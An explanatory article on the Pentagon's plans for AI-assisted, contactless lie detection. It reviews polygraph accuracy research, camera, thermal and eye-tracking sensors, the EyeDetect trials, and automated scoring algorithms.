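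Agencies vet people with background investigations and continuous record checks as well as polygraphs. Dan Meyer, a security clearance lawyer who doubts the science, therefore overstated the case when he called the polygraph "the only tool that we've got" in Federal News Network's *Why agencies still use polygraphs*. But defenders can answer that the other methods may miss a secret that left no record, and that a frightened person might reveal it. This makes the case for using polygraphs to prompt admissions in screening interviews stronger than the case for using them to find a leaker, provided that officials check what people admit and don't punish them for a bad chart alone.

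### What an AI label would add

Marion Oswald, the law professor who co-wrote the British critique, fears that agencies will use new forms of lie detection more as a psychological prop than as a scientific tool, according to *Media Monitor*. Oswald sees the Pentagon's plan as a response to the administration's concern about leaks and "perceived lack of loyalty".

An AI label could make the lie detector a more persuasive prop. Many employees have seen AI do difficult things, and might find it easier to believe that software can spot a lie than that an examiner can. Someone who hopes to charm an examiner may not expect that to work on software. The examiner could also say that "the system rates that answer as 94 per cent likely to be deceptive", which sounds harder to dispute than an opinion about a chart. No known study has measured these effects on federal employees.

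Part of the effect would come from employees who mistakenly fear that something like ChatGPT will read their minds. DCSA said in its statement to Sternstein that it isn't building such a system.

Contactless sensing could weaken deterrence and produce fewer admissions, because the bogus pipeline depends on apparatus that people can see, and a camera can't deter people who don't notice it. Removing the attached sensors may calm people, as supporters of cameras hope, but someone who wants admissions may prefer them to be nervous. The Pentagon may not be able to keep people calm and also get the admissions that nervousness encourages.

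The label would also impress the officials who run the system. The National Research Council thought that belief in the polygraph probably helped deterrence, but worried more that overconfident security officials might relax other precautions because their staff had passed. An agency can't easily persuade its employees that a test is nearly infallible while keeping its managers sceptical, especially since the managers take the test too.

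The Council expected evidence against a technique's validity to make the technique less useful in the long run. An agency that relies on deterrence therefore has a reason not to publish poor accuracy results. But people can still read about the test's weaknesses in a free book from AntiPolygraph.org. Meyer advises people facing a polygraph not to study the subject, because examiners will ask whether they have.

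Belief in the test is also unlikely to fade at the same rate for everyone. A foreign intelligence service can teach its agents how the test works and tell them which spies have passed. The CIA officer Aldrich Ames passed two polygraphs while spying for Moscow. Conscientious employees who follow Meyer's advice would remain afraid for longer, so the test could stop deterring trained spies while still deterring people who were unlikely to betray secrets.

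## The critics' case that no bodily response belongs to lying alone

Fear of the polygraph may be useful even if the test is inaccurate, but the Pentagon is asking Congress to pay for greater accuracy. Many scientists doubt that new equipment can provide much of it. Their argument has three steps:

1. A polygraph records arousal, the bodily alertness that speeds up the pulse, changes breathing and makes the palms sweat.
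2. Lying can cause arousal, but so can fear, anger, mental effort and the stress of facing an accusation.
3. A strong reaction therefore doesn't, by itself, show that someone lied.

The psychologist David Lykken argued that no set of bodily responses occurs only when people lie, according to a tribute from the Federation of American Scientists. Sophie van der Zee, an associate professor at Erasmus University in Rotterdam, made the same point about the Pentagon's plan, telling Amit Katwala for MIT Technology Review that there is "still no Pinocchio's nose". *Media Monitor* relayed her remark from the magazine's article of 25 September 2026.

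Many examiners accept that no bodily response is unique to lying. According to Michigan Public (2025), examiners now say "lie detector" is the wrong name for the polygraph, which people once hailed as a machine that could tell whether someone was telling the truth. "The polygraph does not detect lies," said Thomas Mauriello, a former Defense Department agent.

Defenders reply that the test needs only a correlation with lying, not a unique sign of it. One defender told The Intercept (2023), for an article about the maker of EyeDetect, that nobody could tell liars from truthful people this way unless bodily changes correlated with deception. That is a fair answer to the strictest form of the objection, but the same changes can have other causes, so a positive result still needs checking. The National Research Council pointed out that doctors who screen patients with an imperfect test usually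 have a more accurate one to follow it, and that the polygraph has no such follow-up.

The two sides therefore disagree more about how often arousal from causes other than lying leads to a wrong verdict than about whether the polygraph detects anything. Examiners guard against such errors mainly by using comparison questions.

### What comparison questions can correct

In the earlier example, an official answered a relevant question about giving a document to a reporter and a comparison question about betraying someone's trust. The test assumes that guilty people react more strongly to the relevant question and innocent people to the comparison question. Researchers have long debated this rationale, according to *Reviving the discussion on the rationale underlying the comparison question test*.

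This design deals well with general nervousness. Someone who is anxious about the whole session will react strongly to both questions, and the anxiety largely cancels out when the examiner compares them. Comparing each person's reactions only with their own also avoids much of the problem of differences between people. Lykken reported that Bedouin tribesmen in the Negev reacted far less on the polygraph than Israeli Jews did, so a fixed threshold for sweating would treat the two groups differently.

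But the comparison can't correct for fear that only the relevant question causes. An innocent official may know that investigators suspect someone in the office, and that a failed test could end a career. The question about the reporter is then the most frightening one, even though the official's "no" is true. The question about betraying trust may be embarrassing, but it doesn't put the official's job at risk.

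The numbers in the table are invented to illustrate the problem. Each reaction is the person's general nervousness plus the concern raised by that question.

| Person tested | Reaction to the reporter question | Reaction to the trust question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent and calm | 2 + 1 = 3 | 2 + 3 = 5 | Passes, correctly |
| Innocent and nervous about the whole test | 6 + 1 = 7 | 6 + 3 = 9 | Passes, correctly |
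| Innocent and afraid of taking the blame for the leak | 6 + 5 = 11 | 6 + 3 = 9 | Fails, wrongly |
| Guilty and afraid of exposure | 6 + 5 = 11 | 6 + 3 = 9 | Fails, correctly |
| Guilty but unworried | 2 + 1 = 3 | 2 + 3 = 5 | Passes, wrongly |

An innocent official and a leaker have identical readings if both are frightened or both are calm, so an examiner who had only the charts could not tell them apart.

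Even small differences between the reactions can be enough to make a truthful person appear deceptive. Under the scoring rule described earlier, a total of −6 from 27 comparisons counts as deceptive. An innocent official would score −6 if the reporter question drew a slightly larger reaction in 16 comparisons, the trust question did so in 10, and one was a tie.

The National Research Council cited evidence that some truthful people may be more likely than others to show the reactions examiners expect from liars. These include people whom others believe to be guilty and members of stigmatised groups. The first group matters in a leak investigation, where an officer may already be under suspicion before the test.

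George Maschke had held a security clearance for more than 11 years when he applied to join the FBI in 1994, according to Ars Technica's *Polygraphs have major flaws. Are there better options?* (2026). He says that he told the truth in his polygraph test the next spring and that the examiner judged him deceptive. He later co-founded AntiPolygraph.org. His story fits the critics' explanation, but outsiders cannot check whether every answer was true, which is also the main difficulty in studying the polygraph's accuracy.

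The Council called the theory behind the test "quite weak", particularly the idea that relevant and comparison questions reliably provoke different emotions in guilty and innocent people. A test can still work if its theory is weak, just as aspirin relieved pain long before anyone understood how. To find out how often frightened innocent people fail, researchers have to test people whose honesty they can establish independently.

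### What the accuracy studies found

For its 2003 review, the National Research Council found 57 studies good enough to estimate polygraph accuracy. Fifty were laboratory studies, which supplied 52 sets of results from 3,099 tests. Most of the volunteers were students, military trainees or other people who were easy to recruit, and a typical set of results covered only 48 people. The other seven used 582 real tests from the files of police forces and polygraph examiners.

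In a typical laboratory study, researchers tell some volunteers to commit a mock crime, such as taking money from an office, and then deny it. An examiner tests these volunteers along with others who did not commit the mock crime. The researchers know for certain who is lying because they assigned the roles.

The Council summarised each study with an accuracy index, which is the probability that a randomly chosen liar will get a more deceptive-looking score than a randomly chosen truthful person. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect test 1. The median was 0.86 in laboratory studies and 0.89 in field studies, and the middle half of all the results lay between 0.81 and 0.91.

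The share of correct verdicts depends partly on how strong a reaction the agency counts as a failure, so an index of 0.86 doesn't mean that 86 per cent of verdicts are right. Counting weaker reactions as failures catches more liars but also fails more truthful people. If the scores of liars and truthful people follow bell curves of the same width, a test with an index of 0.86 can catch about 60 per cent of liars while failing 10 per cent of truthful people, or about 84 per cent of liars while failing 30 per cent.

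Among studies in which about 10 per cent of truthful people failed the test, the share of liars caught ranged from 43 to 100 per cent. The Council found no explanation for this variation in the studies' size, quality or funding. The unexplained variation makes it hard to predict how the test will perform in a new setting, even for someone who trusts the average.

The Council also compared concealed information tests with comparison question tests. In a concealed information test, an examiner asks about details that only the culprit would know, such as which of five drawers held the stolen money, and looks for a reaction to the right one. In theory, people react to details they recognise, so an innocent person should react no more to the right drawer than to the others. The median index was 0.88 across 13 sets of results from concealed information tests and 0.85 across 37 sets from comparison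 question tests. The difference was too small to be conclusive, and the concealed information test is of little use for routine vetting, because there is no known crime whose details an employee could recognise.

The Council concluded that polygraph tests about specific incidents can tell lies from truth "at rates well above chance, though well below perfection" in people like those studied, who had no training in beating the test. The Federation of American Scientists reported that the JASON scientists also judged such tests to perform well above chance, but found that the polygraph was not useful for screening.

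The evidence doesn't support the claim that a polygraph is no better than a coin toss. But the Council had a low opinion of the studies behind its numbers. Most of the relevant ones fell below the standard that the National Science Foundation or the National Institutes of Health would normally require for funding.

### The examiners' answer

In 2011 the American Polygraph Association, the examiners' professional body, published its own survey of research on the techniques it considered validated. The survey put their accuracy at 89 per cent for tests about a single event and 85 per cent for tests that cover several issues. It helped prepare for changing standards of practice, and the association's journal has since extended it, for example in the *Addendum to the 2011 Meta-analytic Survey* (2020), on one method of questioning. A 2021 meta-analysis by Charles Honts and colleagues found an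 accuracy index of 0.91.

These figures look much better than the Council's mostly because the two sides count differently. The association's percentages leave out inconclusive tests. If one test in ten is inconclusive and 89 per cent of the rest are right, examiners reach the right verdict in about 80 per cent of all tests. If half the people tested were lying and every test had to produce a verdict, the Council's index of 0.86 would correspond to about 78 per cent correct, and an index of 0.91 to about 83 per cent.

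Critics and defenders roughly agree on what the published studies found but disagree on whether those studies show how the polygraph performs on real suspects and employees.

The psychologists William Iacono and Gershon Ben-Shakhar addressed that disagreement in *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (2019), an update of the Council's review. They examined polygraph supporters' claim that newer research shows accuracy of 90 per cent or better. They concluded that the quality of the research had changed little in 15 years and that the Council's main findings still stood, including its view that the true error rate is unknown. If Iacono and Ben-Shakhar are right, more studies of similar quality can make the average accuracy figure more precise but not more credible.

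### Why accuracy is probably lower in practice

Laboratory studies remove much of the fear that critics worry about. In a mock crime, a student who took no money but fails the test loses nothing, or perhaps a small bonus. The innocent person in the table above, who is afraid of taking the blame, would hardly ever appear in such a study. If that fear is a major cause of false positives (truthful people whom the test marks as deceptive), a mock crime will produce too few of them.

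Defenders can argue that low stakes make the laboratory results too pessimistic. A student who lies about a pretend theft has little to fear, whereas a real leaker faces prison and should react more strongly to the relevant question. The National Research Council took this possibility seriously. Two earlier analyses had linked stronger motivation with higher accuracy, but both were too limited for firm conclusions. Of the laboratory studies of specific incidents that the Council reviewed, only one had results that affected people's lives outside the test room, and it was too small to settle the question.

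The Council still thought laboratory studies probably overstate accuracy, partly because medical tests seldom do as well in general use as in their first trials, when expert staff use them on clear-cut cases. Polygraph researchers likewise tend to have skilled examiners and well-maintained equipment. They test people about a simple event that has just happened, so nobody has forgotten or reinterpreted it.

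Studies of real cases have real stakes, but researchers usually can't know who was guilty unless somebody confesses. Polygraph examiners obtain many of those confessions themselves, which can hide the test's mistakes.

Suppose that police test 100 guilty suspects and only 50 fail, which is no better than chance. Examiners interrogate the 50 who failed, and 30 confess. The 50 who passed go home without confessing. A researcher who later studies only the cases with confessions will find 30 guilty suspects, all of whom failed the polygraph. The test will appear to have caught 100 per cent of the guilty, although it caught only half.

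Studies can miss mistakes about innocent people in the same way. An examiner might have two suspects, one of them guilty, and test the innocent one first. If that person passes, the examiner tests the other, who may fail and confess. The confession shows that the first suspect told the truth, and the study records a correct result. If the innocent suspect fails, the examiner may focus on that person and never test the other. Nobody confesses, the case stays unsolved, and the study leaves out the error.

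Examiners in real cases also know something about the evidence, and their suspicions can affect how they run the test. If the evidence was sound, the test will seem to have confirmed it independently, even though the examiner's expectations helped produce the result.

The laboratory studies, which don't depend on confessions, produced nearly the same median as the field studies. This is only weak evidence that confessions didn't greatly distort the field results, because there are separate reasons to expect both kinds of study to overestimate accuracy, and the seven field results ranged from 0.71 to almost 1. The Council judged that its estimates were "almost certainly higher" than the accuracy of specific-incident tests in actual use, but could not say by how much.

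### The gap between these studies and screening

Only four of the Council's 57 studies simulated screening, the Pentagon's main intended use for the new system. One tested the method that the Department of Energy used to look for spies and saboteurs. In all four, the researchers gave the liars a specific recent incident to lie about, then asked general questions. Accuracy was similar to that in other laboratory studies, which is unsurprising because the liars knew exactly what they were hiding.

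The questions in real screening are less clear. An employee asked "Did you ever reveal classified information to an unauthorized person?" has to think back over a whole career and decide what counts. The Council gave the example of someone who went to the bathroom without turning on a secure screen saver. A conscientious employee might worry about such a lapse and react strongly to the question, while a careless one might not remember it.

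Deception means saying something untrue knowingly and wilfully, as Sternstein noted in reporting criticism of the Pentagon's AI research. An employee who has forgotten a conversation can honestly give a false answer, and another who misunderstands the rules can feel guilty about a true one. To measure a screening test's accuracy, researchers would need to know both what each person had done and what that person believed about it.

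Broad questions weaken the comparison too. "Have you ever mishandled classified information?" resembles the question about betraying trust, because both ask about vague failings over many years. If the relevant and comparison questions are similar, there is less reason to expect liars and truthful people to react to them differently. Screening job applicants poses a further problem, because the agency wants to predict what they will do. Even a correct finding that someone lied about past drug use would not show that they were likely to spy.

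Only one field study in the Council's review directly measured the accuracy of screening job applicants. It had flaws, but its results fitted the expectation that accuracy is lower in real screening. The Council concluded that it was unjustified to apply the specific-incident results to screening, where accuracy was "almost certainly lower".

### When better measurement would help

Kyri Kotsoglou, a professor at Northumbria Law School who co-wrote the British critique of polygraphs for offenders, told Katwala that the Pentagon's plan was "a misguided effort to reduce the complex to something that is tangible", *Media Monitor* reported. Kotsoglou objects to the attempt itself, so a more sensitive instrument would not resolve the objection. Van der Zee's remark about Pinocchio's nose is narrower, and researchers could in principle make it out of date by finding a reliable sign of lying. Van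 der Zee also warned that "if you know how it works, you can beat it", and the National Research Council was also concerned that trained people could reduce the test's accuracy.

Experts in the same article called AI lie detection "the worst of both worlds", according to *Media Monitor*. Stanciuc summarised their worry as AI adding uncertainty to a test that is already weak. AI doesn't have to do that, because good equipment and software could reduce the polygraph errors that come from a loose sensor, a noisy signal or an examiner who misjudges the size of a reaction.

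Even a perfect sensor would not remove other errors. In the table, the innocent official who feared the blame had reactions of 11 and 9. A poor sensor might sometimes reverse those readings and let the official pass, but a perfect one would record them correctly and fail the official every time. It would give the same readings for the frightened leaker, so the test would be more consistent but no better at telling the two people apart.

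The National Research Council predicted that further spending on polygraph technique and interpretation would bring "only modest improvements in accuracy", because so many things besides lying affect the body's reactions. It had also compared newer studies with older ones and found that, if anything, the newer ones reported worse results.

That prediction is more than 20 years old and concerned the signals that polygraphs already recorded. A camera or an algorithm could do better than the Council expected if it found a pattern that examiners had missed. But this would work only if a frightened liar's body responds differently from that of an equally frightened person telling the truth.

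## Whether cameras and eye trackers can take the readings

Each sensor the Pentagon is considering has to meet two standards to help detect lies. Its readings have to match those of a sensor attached to the body, and they have to differ between liars and truthful people. A camera that meets the first standard may still be useless for detecting lies, just as a doctor can take an accurate pulse without learning whether the patient is lying.

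The JASON scientists doubted that remote sensors met the second standard. They considered thermal imaging, eye tracking, radar and a laser method of measuring heartbeats. The Federation of American Scientists reported in 2021 that JASON had found most of the techniques it reviewed unproven for detecting deception, and none of the techniques mature.

### Pulse and breathing from ordinary video

Each heartbeat sends a little extra blood into the skin of the face. Blood absorbs green light strongly, so the colour of the skin changes with the pulse, usually by less than 1 per cent. People can't see the change, but software can recover it in four steps:

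1. It finds the face in each frame and picks out patches of bare skin, often on the forehead and cheeks.
2. It averages the colour of all the pixels in each patch. If the random noise in each pixel is independent, averaging 10,000 pixels cuts the noise by a factor of 100.
3. It compares the red, green and blue values. A flicker in the room lighting changes all three by similar proportions, whereas blood changes green the most, so the software can remove much of the flicker.
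4. It looks for a regular rhythm in what remains. A pattern that repeats 72 times a minute is probably a heart rate of 72.

Breathing is easier to film, because the software only has to follow the chest and shoulders as they rise and fall.

When someone sits still in good light, the better camera programs usually measure heart rate to within a few beats per minute of a contact sensor. Presage Technologies, which built one of the two Polygraph+ prototypes, says in a press release that the US Food and Drug Administration has cleared its camera software for measuring heart and breathing rates. Clearance means the agency found the product substantially equivalent to one already on the market. This is good evidence that the software can take a resting person's pulse.

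A polygraph examiner needs to know how the body reacted in the seconds after each question, and the next question comes about 25 seconds later. A program that looks for the strongest rhythm in a 25-second clip can separate two heart rates only if they are at least roughly 60 ÷ 25 = 2.4 beats per minute apart. With a 10-second clip, the minimum difference rises to 6 beats per minute, so the program could miss a real reaction.

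The program can avoid this limit by timing each beat, but the timing has to be very precise. If a person's heart speeds up from 75 to 78 beats per minute, the interval between beats shrinks by 31 milliseconds, from 800 to 769. An ordinary camera that takes 30 pictures a second takes one every 33 milliseconds, which is slightly longer than that change. Software can estimate what happened between pictures, but it needs a clean signal.

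A camera that always reads four beats per minute too low is less of a problem in a lie test than in a clinic, because the error disappears when the examiner compares one reaction with another. But errors that vary from question to question remain, so a company could report a small average error and still have a sensor too erratic for polygraph work. The useful figure would be how closely the camera reproduces the change that an attached sensor records after each question, but no such figure is known to be public for either prototype.

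Breathing poses a similar problem. Examiners look for shallower or slower breaths, or a brief pause, and an accurate count of breaths per minute can miss all of these. A camera has to measure the depth and timing of each breath, which is harder if the person is wearing a loose jacket.

Blood pressure is even harder for a camera to measure, because it can't squeeze the arm as a cuff does. One indirect method compares when the pulse reaches two parts of the body, such as the face and the hand, since the pulse wave travels faster as pressure rises. Neither prototype is known to measure blood pressure. In the scoring example described earlier, nine of the 27 values came from pulse and blood pressure together, so a camera that recorded only the pulse could not fully reproduce that third of the examiner's score.

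Presage also says that its software measures electrodermal activity, the sweat signal that examiners get from the finger electrodes. Many polygraph researchers consider this the most informative of the traditional signals. But a camera passes no current through the skin, so the software has to estimate conductance from something visible. The regulatory clearance that Presage describes covers heart and breathing rates but not this estimate.

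### Movement, lighting and skin tone

Movement is a serious problem for cameras because turning the head can change the brightness of a cheek far more than a heartbeat does. Answering aloud moves the cheeks too. Some of this error cancels out, since people answer "no" to both relevant and comparison questions. But the error from other movements won't cancel if someone shifts in the chair more often after the question that worries them. The software might then score the movement as a change in pulse.

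Dim or uneven light weakens the colour signal, and so does darker skin, because melanin absorbs light on its way to the blood and back. Camera-based pulse readings therefore tend to be less accurate for people with dark skin, although brighter light, better cameras and more varied training data can narrow the gap.

In a lie test, noisier readings could give dark-skinned employees more inconclusive or wrong results, even if the software were no more likely to err towards "deceptive" than towards "truthful". An overall error figure could hide this if most volunteers had light skin. Evaluators would need to report errors separately by skin tone and check whether the final verdicts also differed.

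Regli and Serrano (2026) write in *A Deployable Sensor Platform for Contactless Health Observations in Uncontrolled Environments* that most research on contactless vital signs takes place in controlled settings, such as when people are sitting at a desk or driving. They worked on equipment for the Triage Challenge, a harder setting where lighting and body position vary more. The challenge is run by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency.

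This limitation is less serious for the Pentagon because a polygraph room resembles the desk setting. The person is seated, the examiner can ask them to keep still, and the agency controls the lights. Good laboratory results might carry over fairly well to such a room, but they would be poor evidence that the same camera could take readings from people walking through a lobby or talking in a meeting.

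### Temperature and sweat from a thermal camera

A thermal camera records the infrared radiation that warm skin emits, so it works in the dark. Skin of every colour emits this radiation in nearly the same way, which makes skin tone much less of a problem than it is for an ordinary camera.

A system like the Altec prototype that Stanciuc described, which tracks skin temperature, pore activity and head movement, could measure sweating by filming the area around the nose and upper lip, where people often sweat under stress. When a pore releases sweat, the moisture evaporates and cools the skin around it, leaving a small cold spot in the image. Software would follow the same patch of skin from frame to frame, count the spots and measure how cold they become. Evaluators could then compare the result with readings from electrodes on the person's fingers. The head tracking may keep the software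 aimed at the right patch, or Altec may treat movement as a separate signal.

The camera has to be close, or have a powerful lens, to see single pores. If a picture 640 pixels wide covers 16 centimetres of face, each pixel covers a quarter of a millimetre. If the same 16 centimetres takes up only 100 pixels, each one covers 1.6 millimetres and the cold spots blur into the surrounding skin. A "contactless" device may therefore work from half a metre away but fail across a room.

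Facial temperature is less precise evidence than sweat. Blood flow changes it, but so do a draught, a hot drink, recent exercise and room temperature. Skin also warms and cools slowly, so the effect of one question may not fade before the examiner asks the next. Glasses block much of the infrared from the skin behind them, and a beard or heavy make-up can interfere with readings elsewhere on the face.

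Researchers tried to score polygraph tests with thermal cameras more than 20 years ago. In one method, they filmed people's faces with a sensitive infrared camera, converted the temperatures into estimates of blood flow and gave the results to a program that classified the people as deceptive or truthful. Researchers can check the blood flow estimates against other instruments. The classification has the same problem as the polygraph, because frightened people who are telling the truth can show the same changes as liars.

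### What an eye tracker measures

An eye tracker shines harmless infrared light at the face and films the eyes. Software finds the dark pupil and the bright reflection of the light on the front of the eye. After the person has looked at a few known points to calibrate the system, the software can calculate where they are looking from the position of the pupil relative to the reflection. It also measures the size of the pupil from the same images.

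EyeDetect, the commercial on-screen test that the Pentagon tried, combines these measurements into what Biometric Update calls a "credibility score". Supporters argue that lying takes more mental effort than telling the truth. Effort makes the pupil widen slightly, and it may change how long a person takes to read a statement or how often they reread it.

If this is right, eye tracking might help distinguish a frightened, innocent official from a liar, because it is meant to detect effort as well as fear. But fear widens the pupil, as effort does. A truthful person may read an accusation twice because it is alarming or badly worded, and a liar who has rehearsed the answer may need little effort to give it.

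The measurement is also easily disturbed. Light can change the diameter of the pupil by several millimetres, whereas mental effort usually changes it by less than half a millimetre, so a slightly brighter screen could mask the effect of effort. The pupil appears narrower when the person looks away from the camera. Seen from 20 degrees off centre, a 4-millimetre pupil looks about 3.8 millimetres wide, a difference as large as many of the changes caused by effort. Good software corrects for this, and the test's designers can keep the brightness of the screen constant. Medication, drooping eyelids and reflections from glasses are harder to control.

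The Pentagon wanted to validate the other sensors by comparing them with what examiners already record. It can't do that with an eye tracker, because a standard polygraph doesn't measure the pupil. Evaluators can compare the tracker with another eye tracker, but to justify adding it to a lie test, they have to check directly whether its readings distinguish liars from truthful people. NCCA, the Pentagon's credibility assessment centre, did that with EyeDetect.

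### The EyeDetect trials

The Intercept reported that an adviser to Converus, the Utah company that makes EyeDetect, said in 2020 that he did not use the system. He said he would be reluctant to use it in the field until other researchers had replicated the results, because the database was small and came mostly from one laboratory.

The Pentagon wanted to establish how accurately such systems classify people as deceptive or truthful, according to the Department of Defense's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2023 Budget Estimates* (2022). NCCA also wanted field data to compare with its "pristine clinical data", which suggests that officials knew good laboratory results might not hold up in the field.

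| Fiscal year | Money | Work on eye tracking |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $3 million for NCCA through the Department of Energy | First study with Oak Ridge National Laboratory |
| 2022 | $3 million added by Congress | Second Oak Ridge study and a trial at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) |
| 2023 | Another $3 million added by Congress | Plans for a third Oak Ridge study, a second DIA trial, a Texas border study and a government algorithm |
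| 2024 | A further addition by Congress | University studies and the Oak Ridge algorithm |
| 2025 | No eye-tracking plans in the request | None planned, because DCSA had moved the funding |
| 2026 | No new money | A plan to collect EyeDetect data in the field remains in the budget text |

Oak Ridge's second laboratory study examined a version of EyeDetect called the Relevant Comparison Test. Its results matched the previous year's, "indicating sub-par performance", according to the Department of Defense's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2024 Budget Estimates* (2023). The department gave no accuracy figures and did not say what standard EyeDetect had missed. NCCA was checking the vendor's performance claims at the time, so "sub-par" may mean worse than Converus claimed, worse than the polygraph, or both.

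Less is known about the trial at the DIA, where NCCA tested staff in specialised training. Biometric Update attributed the phrase "mixed results" to the budget documents, but it does not appear in the 2024 budget book's account of the trial. The Department of Defense wrote only that a second trial would correct "issues uncovered" in the first. Those issues could have been with EyeDetect or with how NCCA set up the trial. Clearer bad news came from Oak Ridge, which had tested the system in two successive years.

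NCCA responded by switching Oak Ridge's next study to EyeDetect's Multi-issue Comparison Test, which covers several topics and so suits screening better. It also planned for Oak Ridge to use machine learning to build a decision algorithm that the government would own. Ownership would let officials inspect the scoring, which a vendor may keep secret. But no algorithm could make the test accurate if liars' eyes behaved too much like those of truthful people.

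For the Texas study, NCCA planned to test a population unlike the one in the Oak Ridge studies, using questions relevant to the border with Mexico. This was a sensible check, because a test based on reading could give different results for people who read slowly or are working in a second language. NCCA planned to work through the University of Maryland's Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security, which was also to evaluate VeriFeye, a trial version of a smartphone app using the same kind of detection. Soldier Systems reported that Texas A&M University won a DCSA contract to study the Converus device through the laboratory's consortium. The University of South Carolina later took part too, according to HigherGov.

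Congress did much to keep the work going. For 2024, the Pentagon requested $2.97 million for the Insider Threat budget line, all for case-management software and none for eye tracking. The line received $12.5 million. HigherGov links the year's eye-tracking work to an addition by Congress but gives no amount, so it is unclear how much of the extra $9.5 million went to EyeDetect and the new algorithm.

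The money is harder to trace after that. Biometric Update reported that DCSA had moved nearly $8 million out of the Insider Threat line, but HigherGov's *Countering Threats Automated Platform* lists the whole 2025 request for the account that received it as $6.1 million. The $8 million may cover more than one year, and it may not have been eye-tracking money, since the old line also paid for case-management software.

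As of December 2026, no results from the second DIA trial, the university studies or the Oak Ridge algorithm are known to be public. DCSA did not rule out eye tracking in its September statement to Sternstein, but it has not said that Polygraph Next will include it. EyeDetect remains the best-documented case of the Pentagon testing a contactless lie detector, and the Pentagon's published assessments of its accuracy are unfavourable.

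### Measuring people without their knowledge

Someone taking a conventional polygraph knows when the recording starts, because an examiner has strapped sensors to their body. They can refuse the sensors or ask the examiner to remove them. A camera can record people without their knowledge, and an ordinary security camera or laptop might capture a usable pulse under good conditions. Software could also analyse the video later, although the compression used in many recordings and video calls destroys some of the faint colour changes used to measure the pulse.

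Secretly detecting lies would be much harder than secretly taking a pulse. An examiner needs carefully worded questions, suitable comparison questions, and a record of when the person heard each one. Without these, a racing heart in a meeting might only mean that someone has just climbed the stairs. The JASON scientists found that the polygraph was not useful for remote application. Eye tracking like EyeDetect's would be especially hard to hide because the person has to sit at a screen and answer a questionnaire.

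A more realistic risk is that someone agrees to an interview without knowing that a camera is measuring their body. Interviewers may already record video, and software could add a pulse reading without changing anything the person can see.

The public descriptions of Polygraph Next do not mention covert use, but they do include "insider threat detection", which could cover either scheduled tests or some form of monitoring. Biometric Update connected the eye-tracking research with a 2024 remark by Heather Green, a DCSA official, that the agency's continuous checks on cleared staff would eventually use a biometric data source. This is weak evidence of a plan to monitor people's bodies, because Green was discussing a system that used criminal records at the time, and "biometric" commonly refers to fingerprints and other means of identifying people.

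Even people who are told about a camera test may not know what they are agreeing to. Presage sells its technology for health monitoring, and the same video that supplies a pulse for a lie test might also reveal an irregular heartbeat. An employee might accept a lie test but not want an employer to have medical information. Informed consent would require DCSA to tell people which signals it takes from the video, when the camera is measuring them, and whether it keeps the footage for later analysis.

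## Whether an algorithm can score a test better than an examiner

The Pentagon plans to use artificial intelligence to turn the sensor readings into a score. Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory developed an automated scoring program called PolyScore in the 1990s. Newer programs use machine learning to find patterns that no human specified.

### From a recording to a verdict

A conventional scoring program works in five steps:

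1. It removes stretches of the recording in which the person moved or took a deep breath.
2. It reduces each reaction to a few numbers, called features, such as how far the skin's conductance rose.
3. It puts the features on a common scale and subtracts the reaction to the comparison question from the reaction to the relevant one.
4. It multiplies each difference by a weight and adds up the results. The developers set the weights by fitting them to old recordings of people they believe lied or told the truth.
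5. It converts the total into a probability and compares that with two thresholds. A result above the upper threshold counts as deceptive, one below the lower threshold counts as truthful, and anything in between is inconclusive.

The table applies steps 3 and 4 to the official in the earlier example, with invented numbers.

| Signal | Reporter question | Trust question | Difference | Weight | Contribution |
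|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweating | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Blood pressure | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Breathing | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 1.0 | −0.2 |
| Total | | | | | 1.4 |

PolyScore uses logistic regression, which turns a total *t* into a probability with the formula 1 ÷ (1 + e^−t). A total of 1.4 gives a probability of 80 per cent. If the thresholds are 70 and 30 per cent, the program classifies the official as deceptive. If the official had sweated more at the trust question, scoring 1.2 instead of 0.6, the total would have been 0.5 and the probability 62 per cent, which is inconclusive.

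The 80 per cent figure means that about four in five people with a similar total in the old recordings were labelled as having lied. It applies to the official only if the official's situation resembles theirs.

A neural network can skip the second step. In *Development of a Deep-Learning-Based Computerized Scoring Algorithm*, Heo and Hwang (2025) fed the signals directly into a network, which worked out its own features. For each of nine pairs of questions, the network gives a probability that the person lied. The nine probabilities add up to a score from 0 to 9, with cut-offs at 3 and 6. Heo and Hwang placed the cut-offs one third and two thirds of the way up the scale, following a hand-scoring method that does the same.

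A network can detect more complicated patterns, but its scores are harder to check because they don't show how much each measurement contributed. In the table, an examiner can see that sweating contributed most of the total and look at the recording for a cough or a loose electrode.

### What software could do better

Software scores tests more consistently than examiners, and it can also check their work quickly. *Building a second-opinion tool for classical polygraph* (Asonov, Krylov and colleagues, 2023) describes the difficulty of getting tests reviewed at Sberbank, a Russian bank that regularly polygraphs staff in sensitive jobs. A second examiner needs at least half as long to review a test as the first took to run it, so company security departments seldom order reviews. Federal programmes already have a second examiner review the charts, so software would mainly save them labour.

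Software might also find patterns that examiners miss because they score each signal separately. For example, a program could learn that a small sweat reaction matters only when breathing changes too.

A better scoring method alone may not improve accuracy much. *Broadening the Use of the Concealed Information Test in the Field* describes a comparison of scoring methods on recordings from 152 people, 80 of whom had stolen a ring in a mock crime. A traditional points system had an accuracy index of 0.90, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two statistical methods each reached 0.92 and made it easier to keep false positives low. The recordings came from concealed information tests, so the gain could be larger or smaller with the comparison questions that the Pentagon's examiners use.

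### Where the labels come from

To learn the difference between liars and truthful people, a program needs recordings that someone has already labelled. The easiest labels to get are examiners' verdicts, which agencies have in their files. But a program trained on them learns to predict what an examiner would say.

The Sberbank team used 2,094 real screening tests labelled in this way. Their program eventually reached an accuracy index of 0.84, which measures how well it agreed with the examiners, not how well it detected liars. A program with a perfect index would have copied all the examiners' mistakes. The team understood this and used the program to look for verdicts that seemed out of line with the rest.

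The researchers picked 39 verdicts in which an examiner had found no deception but the program's score strongly indicated it. Two other examiners then reviewed the recordings without knowing the original result. Both found deception in 13 cases, both upheld the original verdict in 9, and they disagreed with each other in 17. The researchers counted the 13 as confirmed errors, but the study gives no independent evidence that any of those people had lied. It also had no comparison group of unflagged verdicts, so it can't show how often two new examiners would overturn one of those.

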